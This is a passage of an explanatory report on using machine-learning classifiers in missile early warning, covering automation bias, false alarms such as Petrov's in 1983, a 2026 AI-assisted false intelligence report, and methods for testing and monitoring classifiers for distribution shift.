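Their account of Chinese research priorities is more convincing than their conclusion about Chinese procedures. Armed forces rarely publish their rules for using nuclear weapons, so the absence of such rules from engineering journals is weak evidence. Some of the research may also be meant for missile defence, where a false alarm wastes an interceptor instead of risking a nuclear war. According to Hayes, the control station for the US infrared satellites also fuses their data into event reports, although the radars provide a separate check.

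A system could show the fused result alongside each sensor's own assessment. That would preserve most of the benefits of fusion and let an operator see when the radar assessment differs from the fused one. The algorithms for each sensor would still need separate training data, because otherwise their errors would again share a cause.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association welcomes this consensus but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI in the sensors and intelligence systems that inform a leader may create false confidence in the information. A person who freely makes the final decision can still base it on a classifier's mistake.

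Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and colleagues describe its extreme form as users surrendering their judgment to the system in a crisis. They think well-designed automation could also give people more time to decide, so they do not argue for removing it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence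 and how the AI system was described also made a difference.

If the pattern holds for military crews, a short introductory course on AI could be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public, with no training in identifying aircraft and nothing at stake. Changing an answer to match good advice is also sensible, although it becomes a bias if people would follow bad advice just as readily.

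Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Professionals might do better, but the study shows that people don't always use correct information when it is on the screen.

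Automation bias multiplies the effect of distribution shift. In the earlier bell-curve example, a small shift raised a classifier's false positives from one every five months to nearly nine a month. If a crew accepted 1% of them as real, the shift would raise the number of accepted false alarms from one every 40 years to about one a year. If the crew also came to trust the classifier more and accepted 10%, there would be about ten a year.

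### When real threats are rare

Rarity can push people in the opposite direction, because those who seldom find anything tend to stop looking too soon. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

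This effect would lead a warning crew to raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Whether it outweighs automation bias is unknown, because these experiments did not test rare threats that a classifier had already labelled.

The comparison with missile warning also depends on what counts as the threat. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites, evidently a broader count than the Space Force's count of "real" events. If the figure is right, crews get regular practice at recognising launches, but none has seen a nuclear attack on the United States.

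Exercises can fill only part of that gap. Under SI 534-16, a voice report in an exercise can begin with the word "exercise" three times. This prevents a repeat of the 1979 false alarm, but the crew then practises the procedure without having to decide whether the attack is real.

### What Petrov's decision can prove

Stanislav Petrov's judgment in 1983 is the most famous example of a person rejecting a machine's false alarm. It shows that an officer can do so under great pressure, even when the computer reports five launches, but one case is very little evidence of how often officers would.

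Let *q* be the chance that a duty officer correctly rejects such an alarm. One success in one trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of *q* below 5%. Adding seven other strategic false alarms (1960, the two in late 1979, the three in March and June 1980, and 1995) gives eight successes in eight trials. This raises the lower limit to about 69%, the solution of *q*^8 = 0.05. Even this record would be consistent with people failing almost one time in three.

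The calculation treats the eight cases as comparable and independent, which they were not. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, since a failure could have started a nuclear war and left few people to study it. Because every one of these alarms was false, an officer who automatically dismissed all warnings would have had the same perfect record, but would also have dismissed a warning of a real attack.

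Hayes reproduces some figures from the early 1980s that have the same limitation. The number of US conferences to evaluate possible threats had increased fourfold since the late 1970s, but only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference. Staff were clearly filtering out most events, but the data include no real attack, so nobody can tell how well staff would have recognised one.

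Petrov gave three reasons at various times for having judged the alarm false. He said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that other sources did not confirm the launches. The first reason would not have exposed the 1979 false alarm, because the exercise data showed a mass attack. The second would have been harder to justify if the system had run for ten years without a false alarm. Only checking other sources would work against most kinds of false positive, and those sources must be independent.

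People do not always catch the error, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 did not.

### Showing "flash" instead of "launch"

One proposal is for the operator's screen to report what the sensor measured, such as "flash", instead of a conclusion such as "launch". In 1983, Petrov's screen showed the word for "launch". An infrared sensor detects only light, so the word "flash" would leave the operator to judge whether there was a launch and prompt them to consider what else could have caused the light.

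Besides a different word, a useful display would need more information, such as the brightness over time, the position of the sun relative to the satellite, and whether any radar covers the area. In the sunlit-cloud example, it would show that the radar reading was evidence against an attack.

There are good objections to hiding the classifier's label from the crew. A crew that handles about nine candidate events an hour cannot identify each one from raw measurements, especially when troops under missile attack need a warning within minutes. Software would still have to decide which flashes to show, so a classifier's errors would still affect the display. Crews might also learn to read "flash" as "launch" within a few weeks.

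Those objections are strongest for theatre warning, where speed matters most. For strategic warning, a sensible compromise would be to show the measurements first and the classifier's label a few seconds later, so that the operator has to form a view before seeing the label. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered in that order, and many experiments on advice use it, but there seems to be no published test of either display with warning crews. Researchers could run one on a simulator by giving each version to half of the crews and including some false positives among the recorded events.

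### The false report about a Chinese ship

In a recent case, an AI error passed through several people before anyone caught it. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that a false intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

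Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* sets out CNN's account of how this happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
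4. Military officials received the report and treated it as ordinary intelligence.
5. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake.

Four anonymous sources described the move to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. Aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so the account depends on those sources.

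This was a failure of checking. Although no sensor classifier was involved and nobody has reported a link to distribution shift, the way the error spread is relevant to missile warning. Public information and intercepted signals could have served as separate checks, but one chatbot combined them into a single conclusion. The standard format then removed a clue that might have made readers cautious. The report would have been easier to question if it had listed what each source contained and which parts a chatbot had interpreted.

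Some retellings go beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* mentions nuclear arms on board in its headline, although the report concerned components. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but nuclear war would have required many further decisions by both governments. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the US military came close to boarding the vessel.

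CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar adds that no information is available on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. Without that information, nobody outside the military can tell whether a required review caught the mistake or someone happened to look again in time.

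## Testing a classifier before it enters service

Developers can find many of a classifier's false positives before a crew has to catch them. The tests below are in the order a developer would run them, except that a developer who uses synthetic data should start checking it against real recordings right away. The first two tests need only archived recordings, and the last needs months of live data.

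### Holding out periods, sites and sensors

The developer sorts the archive by date, place and instrument and keeps whole blocks out of training. For example, a classifier might be trained on three satellites' recordings from 2022 to 2024 and then be tested on a fourth satellite's recordings from 2025. Holding out the year and the satellite separately first helps, because if the classifier fails on the combined block, the developer can't tell which of them caused the failure.

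Testing on held-out blocks exposes errors from the kinds of change that have already happened between one block and another. It can miss errors from new kinds of change, such as a detector twice as sensitive as any in the archive. Passing on four satellites also proves little about a fifth, just as passing in four regions proved little about a fifth in the explosion tests. Experiments support the method, since time-ordered tests on malware and region-by-region tests on explosions both revealed losses in performance that random splits had hidden.

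A held-out block also becomes less useful each time a developer checks a score on it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier, all with a true false positive rate of 1%, on the same 1,000 harmless events. Each version should produce about ten false positives. If the versions err independently, the best-scoring one will probably produce only about five, so the developer can pick it and report a rate of 0.5% even though its true rate is still 1%.

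The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that the developers never receive. The set must share no recordings with the training data and must include unfamiliar kinds of example as well as familiar ones.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) seems to conflict with holding out a whole satellite's recordings for testing, because it tells testers to verify that the training and test portions are "statistically similar", and one satellite's recordings will not be statistically similar to the rest. It is sensible to use both a random split, to see whether the classifier has learned its task, and a held-out satellite, to see whether that learning carries over to a satellite it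 was not trained on.

### Testing on backgrounds alone

The developer trains a second classifier on recordings with the object removed, leaving only the background, as in the MSTAR experiments. If this second classifier does better than chance, the recordings contain a shortcut. For satellite tracks, the background should include everything that does not come from the object, such as the detector's temperature and the time of day.

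The developer can test whether the full classifier uses the background as a shortcut by moving recorded flares onto other backgrounds and checking whether the scores change. Blanking out the object also hides any shortcut in the object itself. For example, if all the "threat" examples came from a simulator that draws flames too smoothly, a smooth flame would predict the label, but blanking out the object would remove the flame. The supporting experiments used radar images of vehicles, so they are only indirect evidence for infrared tracks.

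This test requires retraining the classifier, which is difficult when the testers do not have the training data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for US military programmes because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. To address this, the Department of Defense manual makes programme managers responsible for giving testers access to the training data.

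### Noise, calibration drift and missing data

Next, the developer alters recorded events to imitate realistic faults. Raising every reading by 1%, 2% and then 5% imitates calibration drift, and deleting scans imitates a lost connection. The developer should make these changes in the raw sensor data, because a detector that reads high may also cause the tracking software to create extra tracks. A graph of the false positive rate against the size of each change shows whether errors increase gradually or performance can, in the guidebook's words, "suddenly break".

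Faults can also occur together. Testing every combination of five fault types at four levels each would take 4⁵, or 1,024, tests, but 16 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of levels from any two fault types. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three or more conditions coincide, as in the 1983 false alarm.

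The evidence here is mostly experimental, such as the radar tests with brightened ground. For a simple classifier, a developer can also prove a limit. Suppose the raw score is a weighted sum of measurements:

raw score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

If no measurement is wrong by more than *δ*, the score cannot rise by more than *δ*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + |*w*₃|). With weights of 2, −1 and 3 and errors of at most 0.1, the limit is 0.6. A harmless event with a raw score more than 0.6 below the threshold therefore cannot become a false positive through such errors. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends supplementing physical testing with formal methods, which include proofs of this kind. A proof covers only the errors it describes, so a fault that nobody thought of can still cause a false positive.

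### Searching simulations for harmless events that score as threats

An archive may not contain the rare conditions that cause the worst false positives, but a developer can look for them in a simulator. The search starts with a harmless simulated event, such as a sunlit cloud. A program changes the sun's angle or the cloud's height slightly, keeps the change if the classifier's score rises, and repeats. After thousands of steps, it may reach an alignment that random sampling would almost never produce.

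The search produces a list of suspicious conditions, not an error rate, because it is designed to find failures regardless of how often each condition occurs. Some results may reflect flaws in the simulator, so the developer has to compare each one with real recordings made under the most similar conditions. If the search finds nothing, it may have started in the wrong places.

For missile warning, the support comes from expert opinion. The Department of Defense manual lists fuzz testing, a related method in which a program generates random and unexpected inputs, but reports no results.

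### Checking synthetic data against measured data

Developers may use synthetic data for training as well as for this search. In either case, they need to know how closely it matches real recordings. This is hard to judge, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, because a classifier learns relationships between many features and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter.

Comparing real and simulated launches one feature at a time can miss differences in how features vary together. Suppose brightness and speed each have the same distribution in real and simulated launches. In real launches the two have a correlation of 0.9, so bright objects are usually fast, but the simulator draws them independently. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on either feature would find no difference. A classifier trained on the simulated launches could not learn that brightness and speed go together,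 so it might classify a bright but slow-moving forest fire as a missile.

The guidebook suggests principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For two features with variance 1 and correlation *r*, the variances along those directions are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*. These would be 1.9 and 0.1 for the real launches but 1 and 1 for the simulated ones, so the difference would be obvious. But this method can miss curved relationships and rare events.

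The guidebook also recommends checking which features influence the classifier most on real and on synthetic inputs, and watching during training for a gap in performance between the two. Developers can also train a separate classifier to distinguish real recordings from simulated ones. If it succeeds, they can look for the differences it used.

Too many synthetic examples in the training data can also cause false positives. Testers call it "giraffing" when a model reports giraffes that aren't there because its training pictures contained too many of them. A simulator can produce any number of launches, so a developer could easily cause the same problem with missiles.

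None of these checks can find an effect that is missing from both the simulator and the measured recordings. If a simulator leaves out sunlight reflected from high cloud, two classifiers that agree whenever that sunlight is absent will get identical scores, even if one of them mistakes every sunlit cloud for a launch. More simulations can't separate them, because those also leave out the sunlight. The same argument applies to any simulator and any effect it omits. In 1960, a simulation of the Thule radar that included only objects within its planned range would never have produced an echo from the moon.

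Developers can check simulated test launches and forest fires against real ones, but they have no real large nuclear attack to check a simulated one against. Department policy requires developers to validate the data behind their models, but when the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the department had issued no guidance on validating training datasets.

### Running silently beside the existing system

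In the last test, the classifier labels live data, but no crew sees the labels and no warning depends on them. Analysts later compare the labels with the existing system's decisions. If the two disagree on 60 of a month's 6,500 candidate events, the analysts can concentrate on those 60. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because both systems may have made the same mistake.

Silent running, in which the classifier processes live data but the crew doesn't see its labels, is the best way to find problems that don't appear in archived data, such as delays, mismatched software and an unexpected mix of events. But it can't test how a crew will react to the labels, and it will probably miss conditions that occur once in ten years. If the run is error-free, the rule of three gives a proven upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, provided that later months resemble the test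 months. Experts also believe that such a run is a good guide to safety in a crisis, but there is little evidence for this.

Engineers also have to leave the classifier unchanged during the test. Confirming a false positive rate of 0.003% takes about 15 months of error-free data, so a team that retrains its classifier every month would never finish testing any version.

### What US rules require

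The main US rules on testing military AI are not specific to missile warning. The Department of Defense manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers AI-enabled systems that the department acquires, whether or not they are weapons. It lists missile defence as an example, and its wording would also cover a learned warning classifier. Test plans must identify synthetic data and include measures to recheck when a system gets new sensors or data feeds. The manual sets no maximum false positive rate. It excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.

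The guidebook applies just as widely but is only advice. Directive 3000.09 is narrower because it concerns autonomy in weapons. It could apply to an interceptor that selects its own targets, but it would not apply to a classifier that only reports what it detects. The Department of Defense (2025) discusses that directive in a separate guidebook on autonomous systems, completed in September 2025.

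*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, found that the Air Force could not test AI with nearly the rigour it applied to its other weapons, according to Federal News Network. Blatt (2023), in *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development*, reports that the study called for immediate and sustained investment, including in testing. The advice is not binding, but it is relevant to the warning satellites because the Space Force, which is part of the department, runs them.

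Policy has since moved towards speed. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy for all its forces. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) says the strategy lists testing among the areas where officials should eliminate "blockers". A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in a statute. The manual is a policy document, so the board could presumably waive much of it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a critical commentary, argues that this turns oversight into a negotiable exception. The strategy does call for continuous testing, according to AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), but it also calls for rapid model updates, which are hard to combine with a silent run of many months.

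The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing has also shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an account of a GAO audit, reports that staffing later rose to 45, while the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, and GAO identified a risk but no case of a faulty system reaching troops.

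Unnamed sources in Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) linked the cuts partly to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile defence project. In his memo, Hegseth gave a different reason, that the office did redundant work.

A second office, in charge of the responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

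GAO reports that the department plans to revise its test policies for weapon systems by the end of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and creating a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### Independent reviews or staged fielding?

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for fail-safe reviews that go beyond testing individual programs. A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. Williams wants these reviews to cover AI because it interacts with many parts of a nuclear force. She writes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that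 many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

Williams also doubts an assumption behind earlier reviews, that technologies "can be adequately tested and validated". The Department of Defense guidebook partly supports her doubt, stating that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. But a test can be adequate for a limited task without being comprehensive. Her doubt is much more convincing for a program that assesses whether a nuclear attack is under way than for a false-track filter, because engineers have thousands of examples to test the filter on and none for the program.

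Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, goes further and proposes a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command systems. In her fictional scenario, a system trained on synthetic data correctly detects every test launch, then mistakes a routine submarine drill in unusual atmospheric conditions for an attack. A silent run would be unlikely to catch that error. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) recommend safeguards specific to nuclear operations but expect that AI could also lower some risks, for example by giving leaders more time to decide.

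The opposing view is that staged fielding and operator review are enough. Developers would give a classifier to a few crews, let operators overrule it, correct its mistakes and then expand its use. On this view, real operations produce conditions that no test designer would think of, and a long delay is harmful because crews must go on sorting about 1,200 false tracks for every real event. The January 2026 strategy comes closest to making this official policy. It calls for "continuous field experimentation" and feedback within days, although it is not about warning systems. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019) makes the related argument that machine learning could help identify false positives from sensors and that commanders can manage the risks of adopting it.

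This view is reasonable for theatre warning, where missiles are common and operators soon learn whether a label was right. It is much weaker for strategic warning, because crews would see no nuclear attacks during the early stages and might come to trust the classifier after a long quiet period. Staged fielding also depends on people watching for errors. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten military AI projects, three of whom did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

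Independent reviewers would have no recordings of a nuclear attack either, but they could notice that an infrared classifier and a radar classifier were trained on the same simulations. Testing either classifier alone would not reveal this. Reviews and staged fielding therefore work better together.

### A test plan for a new satellite

Suppose a filter was trained on three years of tracks from four infrared satellites, A to D. It keeps 20% of false tracks and discards the rest. A fifth satellite, E, has a new type of detector and will add about 3,000 false tracks a month. The test results below are invented.

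1. **Set the limits.** Before testing, the engineers agree that the filter may keep at most 30% of E's false tracks, or about 30 a day, and lose at most 1% of real launches. A separate team locks away the last six months of the archive.
2. **Hold out each satellite in turn.** The engineers train the filter on three satellites and test it on the fourth. It keeps between 22% and 26% of the false tracks from A, C and D, but 41% of those from B.
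3. **Test the backgrounds.** A classifier that receives only the background has an AUC of 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of the recorded launches came from D, which has a high background level, and B's level is almost as high. Without B's false tracks in training, the filter treated a high background as a sign of a launch. E could trigger the same error. The engineers reweight the training data so that launches make up an equal share of every satellite's tracks. The background AUC falls to 0.52, and the filter now keeps 25% of B's false tracks.
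4. **Damage the recordings.** A calibration error of 5% has little effect, but deleting one scan in ten raises the false positive rate to 48%. The software had filled each gap with a zero, so the next reading looked like an engine igniting. The engineers make it mark gaps as missing, and the rate falls to 24%.
5. **Search a simulator of E.** The highest-scoring harmless events are sunlit clouds near the equinox. The archive contains only 12 similar recordings, and the filter keeps nine of them. The engineers add the sun's angle as a feature, but 12 recordings are too few to confirm that this works.
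6. **Use the locked data once.** The separate team runs the finished filter on the six months of tracks. It keeps 23% of the false ones, so the engineers go ahead.
7. **Run silently on E's live data.** The run starts in early September so that its first month includes an equinox. Radars and the older satellites help analysts decide which tracks are real.

After a month, the filter has kept 24% of E's 3,000 false tracks. Fires and clouds produce groups of similar tracks, so the engineers count them as only 300 independent ones. The upper limit at 95% confidence is then:

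0.24 + 1.645 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300) = 0.28

That is below the 30% limit. The engineers also check the sunlit clouds separately, since a few dozen bad errors could go unnoticed in the average.

The filter's miss rate takes longer to test. The engineers need 299 launches without a miss to show that the filter misses at most 1% of launches. If E observes a third of about 1,000 missiles a year, that will take nearly 11 months, and a single miss would extend it to about 17. An attack with 200 similar missiles would speed up the count but provide much less evidence than 200 separate launches.

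The engineers can therefore introduce the filter in two stages. After the first month, operators may see its labels, but every track stays on their screens. The filter may hide tracks only after it has passed the launch test. If the engineers retrain it before then, the count of launches goes back to zero.

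## Monitoring a classifier in service

Tests before service cover the changes that developers have recorded or thought of. Later, detectors age, engineers update the tracking software and countries build new missiles. A monitor is software that checks for the effects of such changes while the classifier is running. Engineers can use one to answer three different questions:

| Question | Does it need correct labels? | Earliest answer | Main weakness |
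|---|---|---|---|
| Is this event unusual? | No | Immediately | The classifier may still label an unusual event correctly |
| Has the stream of events changed? | No | After a dozen or more events | The change may be harmless |
| Has the error rate risen? | Yes, for some events | Once enough labels arrive | Labels can be slow or missing |

In missile warning, some labels arrive quickly. Radar can confirm or rule out some detections within minutes, and an intercontinental missile lands within about half an hour. A forest fire is identifiable hours later because it is still burning. A brief flash over the open ocean may never get a reliable label. In a nuclear attack, the label would arrive too late for a monitor to be useful.

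Counting false positives takes much less work than counting missed launches. Analysts can count false positives by checking only the events that the classifier labelled as threats, perhaps a handful a month, but to count missed launches they have to search the thousands it labelled harmless. If one in 1,000 of those were really a launch, a random sample of 100 would contain no launches about 90% of the time.

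### Flagging a single event

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging an input as unlike the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods. Many rely on the classifier's confidence or the input's distance from the training data.

A confidence method flags events for which the classifier's confidence is low. If a score *s* between 0 and 1 stands for the probability of a threat, the confidence is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. The monitor would flag an event that scores 0.52 and pass one that scores 0.97.

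A confidence check fails when the classifier is confident and wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. A shortcut has the same effect. In the earlier worked example, a harmless event against the wrong background scored 0.95, so the check would have passed it. The check also flags ordinary inputs that are ambiguous, such as a photograph containing two familiar objects.

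A distance method starts from the features, the numbers that a network computes just before it chooses a label. For each class, software calculates the mean *μ* of the training recordings' features and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance *d* of a new event with features *z* is then given by:

*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The monitor flags an event that is far from every class. In the earlier example, the brightness and speed of real launches each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. An event 2 units above the mean on both has a distance of 2.1 from that class. An event 2 units brighter but 2 units slower than the mean has a distance of 8.9, because bright launches are almost always fast.

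The distance is useful only if the network has learned features that distinguish the new event from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features were very similar. The distance method had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived, because nothing in training makes a classifier learn what separates its own classes from everything else. Among the remedies they tried, training on unusual images helped to detect most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. In missile warning, that loss would outweigh the gain, since a new satellite mostly produces altered versions of familiar events. Their argument does show that no method of this kind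 can catch every unfamiliar event, but a monitor that catches some could still be worth having.

### How well the detectors work

In recent tests, detectors of unfamiliar inputs did poorly on difficult cases. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs from a standard image set that show objects outside the set's 1,000 classes. The photographs were unusually hard, because people had originally mistaken every one for a familiar class. The researchers tested 21 detectors on eight conventionally trained classifiers. When the detectors accepted 95% of ordinary images, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the eight classifiers.

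At that setting, a detector also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. Suppose a system receives 6,500 candidate events a month, 1% of them are of a new kind, and the detector catches 36% of those. It would flag about 23 new events and 322 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in 15 would be right.

Some of the higher scores in the literature may be inflated, because some developers fit their detector to examples of unusual images and then test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested such detectors on a collection left out of the fitting. On one benchmark, the AUC of a simple fitted detector fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no fitting. The detector had learned to recognise a particular collection, much as the radar classifiers learned to recognise a particular field. Choosing a single constant on a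 separate validation set did not inflate the results. For missile warning, a detector should be tested on a whole type of oddity that its developers never used to tune it.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that remote sensing has received relatively little attention in this field. One of the most relevant experiments comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated radar images of vehicles with heavy added noise. They then flagged any new image whose features lay too far from the nearest training example, with a limit that should flag about 1% of familiar images. The ranges below cover the four networks they examined closely:

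| Test images | Share flagged | Correct among unflagged | Correct among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real, from a much higher angle | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |

The detector flagged most of the clean simulated images for three of the four networks, but the networks classified nearly all of the flagged images correctly. At the higher angle, the network with the most flagged images was the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not a good proxy for error.

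That seems right for judging a whole batch of data, but the reported figures are more encouraging for single images. On the real images from similar angles, every network's error rate was 1.6 to 2.7 times as high on flagged images as on unflagged ones. A flag there was a reason to check the image again, though the networks still labeled most flagged images correctly.

### Why a daily test misleads

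A few odd events cannot show whether conditions in general have changed, so engineers also need to compare groups of events. They could run an ordinary statistical test every day, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Suppose nothing has changed and each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alert. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in 30 days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

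Over a year, the staff could expect about 18 false alerts and would probably learn to ignore them.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, but monitoring has no fixed last day. Engineers can give day *i* a share of (6/*π*²) × 5%/*i*², because those shares add up to 5% over an unlimited time. By day 30, however, the permitted chance of a false alert is about 0.003%, so only a very large change would trigger the test.

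In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) demonstrated both problems in simulations. An ordinary confidence bound stayed within its nominal 10% error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the error rate soon exceeded 10%. Corrections like those above made the bound much less sensitive.

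### Betting on which recording is newer

Sequential methods allow engineers to look at the evidence as often as they like. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built one that needs no labels:

1. Set aside a random sample of old recordings.
2. Train a small network on the other old recordings to guess which of two is more recent.
3. Pair each new recording with one from the set-aside sample, and have the network guess which is new.
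4. Start a running number at 1. Multiply it by 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one.
5. Issue an alert if the number reaches 100. Otherwise, add the new recording to the training data, update the network and continue.

If nothing has changed, the two recordings are interchangeable and any network will be right half the time. The average multiplier is then (1.46 + 0.54)/2, or 1, so the running number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. The chance that the running number ever reaches 100 and triggers a false alert is therefore also at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone checks it.

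The multipliers also determine how soon an alert can come, which here is after 13 correct guesses in a row at the earliest. In the long run the number grows only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so this version could miss a change that lets the network guess correctly 60% of the time. Multipliers closer to 1 would eventually catch that change but would take longer to detect large ones.

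Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway as day turned to night. It issued an alert after 14 images on average and never missed the change in 100 runs. An earlier method took 161 images on average and missed the change in 34 runs. In 300 runs without a change, the new method issued two false alerts, within its 1% limit. In a laboratory experiment with a small floating robot, the team gradually covered the visual target the robot used for docking. The method issued an alert on the 21st attempt, and the robot first failed on the 30th.

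The guarantee requires each sample to come from a separate episode, so Luo and colleagues took only one image from each simulated taxi run. A warning system would have to take only one recording from each fire or cloud bank. The method is meant for gradual change, not a single sudden event.

More seriously, the guarantee covers only periods in which nothing changes. For a warning satellite, the sun's angle changes daily and fires come and go with the seasons, so the monitor could correctly report a change every autumn. Engineers could compare each week with the same weeks of earlier years, but a new satellite has no data from earlier years.

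### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore changes that do no harm. Their method follows the classifier's errors directly:

1. Choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the largest acceptable increase in its average.
2. From labelled test data, calculate an upper bound on the classifier's original error rate.
3. Whenever new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on its average error rate in service, using a type of bound that stays valid however often anyone recalculates it.
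4. Issue an alert if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the acceptable increase.

Engineers can set the two bounds so that the chance of ever issuing a false alert is at most 5%, or whatever figure they choose. The method needs a loss with a fixed maximum and true labels, though the labels can arrive late. One version allows the data to keep drifting, as long as the events are independent.

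In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested their monitoring method on new digits altered in several ways. Moving the digits within the image was the only alteration that consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. The method raised no alarm for the other alterations.

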